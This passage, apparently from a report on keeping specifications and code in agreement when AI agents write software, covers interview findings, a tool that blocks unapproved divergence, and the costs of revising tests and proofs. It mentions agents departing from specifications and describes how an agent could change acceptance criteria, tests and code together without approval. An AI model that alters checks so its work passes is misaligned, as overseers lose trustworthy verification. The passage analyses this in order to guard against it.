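Many interviewees also skipped much of the reading. Seven read specifications in full, seven read parts or skimmed them, and five left the review mainly to AI agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specifications together. In the public projects, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines of a specification, although people may have discussed the specifications elsewhere.

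Agents drafted the specifications for nearly all the interviewees, who supplied the intent and corrected the result. Eleven interviewees kept some human control over the acceptance criteria or tests, for example by defining the behaviour that a test should check and letting an agent write the code for it. Only two of them described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. This fits the idea that people should put their effort into acceptance criteria, but the groups are small and may differ in other ways, and nobody counted defects.

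The study distinguishes two ways a program can come to differ from its specification. Eight interviewees had seen agents depart from the specification while writing the program, for example by writing 60 instead of 30. Seven had seen a specification become outdated because somebody later changed the program on purpose. Automated comparisons can reveal that a program and its specification differ, but a person still has to decide which is wrong.

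Some specifications go stale because they fix too much. An estimated 77.6% of specifications in the public projects describe how to build the program as well as what it should do, and three-quarters of these name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. If a specification names a function, renaming that function makes the specification wrong, even though users would notice no difference. The researchers suggest keeping such details in a part that applies only to the current change, so that the lasting part describes behaviour that people care about.

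They also report that 81.5% of the files have only one recorded commit. This is weak evidence of neglect, because many of these files are records of finished changes, which nobody should need to edit, and the count leaves out any edits made before a file moved to a new folder.

### The Spec Growth Engine

One response is to refuse any change that leaves the program and specification in disagreement. Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, proposes a tool that does this. Each part of a system has a file that states what the part promises, how to test it, which other parts it may use and which code belongs to it. A companion paper, *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026), describes the checks, none of which uses an AI model:

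1. The engine finds which parts of the program use which others and compares this with what the specification files declare. An undeclared connection blocks the change.
2. A part can count as verified only if it has recorded, passing tests for its acceptance criteria. A later change makes those results invalid, so the tests have to run again.
3. The engine classifies each change to a specification by what it could break. If somebody removes or rewords a promise that other parts rely on, the affected parts cannot count as verified until a person accepts the change. The project's owner can delegate some of these decisions to an AI reviewer, subject to later confirmation.

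Anyone, including an agent, may request an exception to a rule, but only a person may grant one. Each exception has an expiry date, after which it blocks further changes until somebody renews it or fixes the problem.

If a session limit changed from 30 minutes to 60, the comparison of connections would not detect it, because the same parts of the program would still use each other. A test for the 30-minute limit would detect the change, but the engine automatically accepts changes to acceptance criteria when its other checks pass, and lists them for a person to read afterwards. If the limit is specified only in the acceptance criteria, an agent could change it there, in the test and in the program without prior approval. A team can prevent this by writing the limit into the part's promises and marking the part as protected.

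Even a perfect version of the engine would only detect disagreement between texts. If the specification, test and program all use 30 minutes and a new security policy requires 10, the engine would find no disagreement, although all three are out of date. Grabowski's claim that the engine makes divergence "a structural impossibility" is therefore too strong if it means divergence from intent. It is also too strong if it means divergence in behaviour, because the proposed design only issues a warning when a promise has no test.

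The evidence that the engine works is one small example by its creator, a game of guessing a number from 1 to 100. The first version passed all 43 tests and every check by the engine. An AI reviewer then compared it with a written goal and found three gaps. For instance, the goal ruled out saving data between runs and using the internet, but no test would have failed if the game had done either. After a revision, the reviewer noticed that no test checked whether the secret number varied. A second revision closed that gap, and the final version had 47 tests.

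The example shows that the checks can run on a real program and that passing them is not enough. It does not show that projects with the engine have fewer faults, because there was no comparison with projects without it. The same AI model also wrote the specification and the code and reviewed the result, so it could have missed its own misunderstandings. When the human asked for a shorter version of one specification with the same meaning, the engine raised a false alarm by classifying the rewording as a breaking change. This is a reasonable precaution, but people who face many such alarms may start approving changes without reading them.

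### What a change costs

Changing a specification makes old and new results hard to compare. Suppose program A passes 80 of 100 tests in March, and in April the organisers remove ten faulty tests. Program B then passes 78 of the remaining 90, or 87%. A might have passed anywhere from 70 to 80 of those 90 tests, which is 78% to 89%, so nobody can tell from the totals which program is better. If the organisers kept A's result on each test, they can recalculate its score. If they had rewritten the ten tests instead of removing them, they would have to run A again.

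Proofs can also need repair, and who has to repair them depends on the direction of the change. The search contract discussed earlier requires the program to return the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted list. If the contract's author relaxes it to allow any position of k, the proof for the search program remains valid, because the leftmost position is still allowed. But another program may rely on the old guarantee to count the occurrences of k by starting at the returned position and moving right. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it counts three 20s from position 1 but only two from position 2. That program can now return the wrong count, and its proof no longer holds.

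If the promise is made stricter instead, programs that use the search keep their proofs, but the search program needs a new one. A small edit to a widely used definition can therefore require far more work than a large edit to a function that nothing else uses.

Some of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees said that proofs are hard to maintain as code changes, but AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalisation suggests. The effort of producing new proofs is therefore now a weaker reason to keep a bad specification, although people still need time to check the new specification.

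A change can also start the kind of dispute a fixed contract is meant to prevent, about whether somebody unfairly altered the requirements. Buyer and supplier can avoid much of this by judging finished work against the version in force when it was delivered and applying the new version only to later work.

### Leaving a flawed text in force

People who have relied on a specification have a claim to be judged by it, even if it turns out to be flawed. Also, if anyone can reopen a specification after seeing a result, everyone who dislikes the result has an incentive to find fault with the specification. For example, the Clay Mathematics Institute left the external force in its Navier–Stokes problem after OpenAI used one. Removing it then would have looked like a reaction to the result.

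A repair can also be worse than the fault. A hurried fix to a test may make it reject correct programs, and everyone then has to adapt to the new mistake. Publishing a list of known faults is often enough until the next scheduled revision. Users can take the faults into account, and the editors have time to check the corrections before making them together.

The argument for reopening is that a flawed specification keeps doing damage while it remains in force. Agents that optimise against it will keep finding the flaw, and developers will keep building on programs that should have failed. A list of known faults does not help patients or customers who never see it. Waiting can also make the repair more work, because a promise that two programs rely on today may have 20 depending on it next year, and each may need new tests or a new proof.

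Leaving the text alone is better if the check serves a contest or experiment that will end soon, the people who use the results know about the flaw, and the harm is confined to a score, a prize or a payment. The case for leaving it alone is much weaker if the next revision has no date, because the flaw can then remain indefinitely.

Reopening a frozen specification is the better choice if people outside the agreement bear the harm, or if the harm will grow before the next review. The change must not come from the person whose failed work it would rescue, and old results must stay labeled with the version they passed. If a 30-minute session limit only annoys customers, the company can wait until the next release to change it. If the limit is 60 minutes and strangers are getting into accounts left open on library computers, the company should change it today and rerun the tests.
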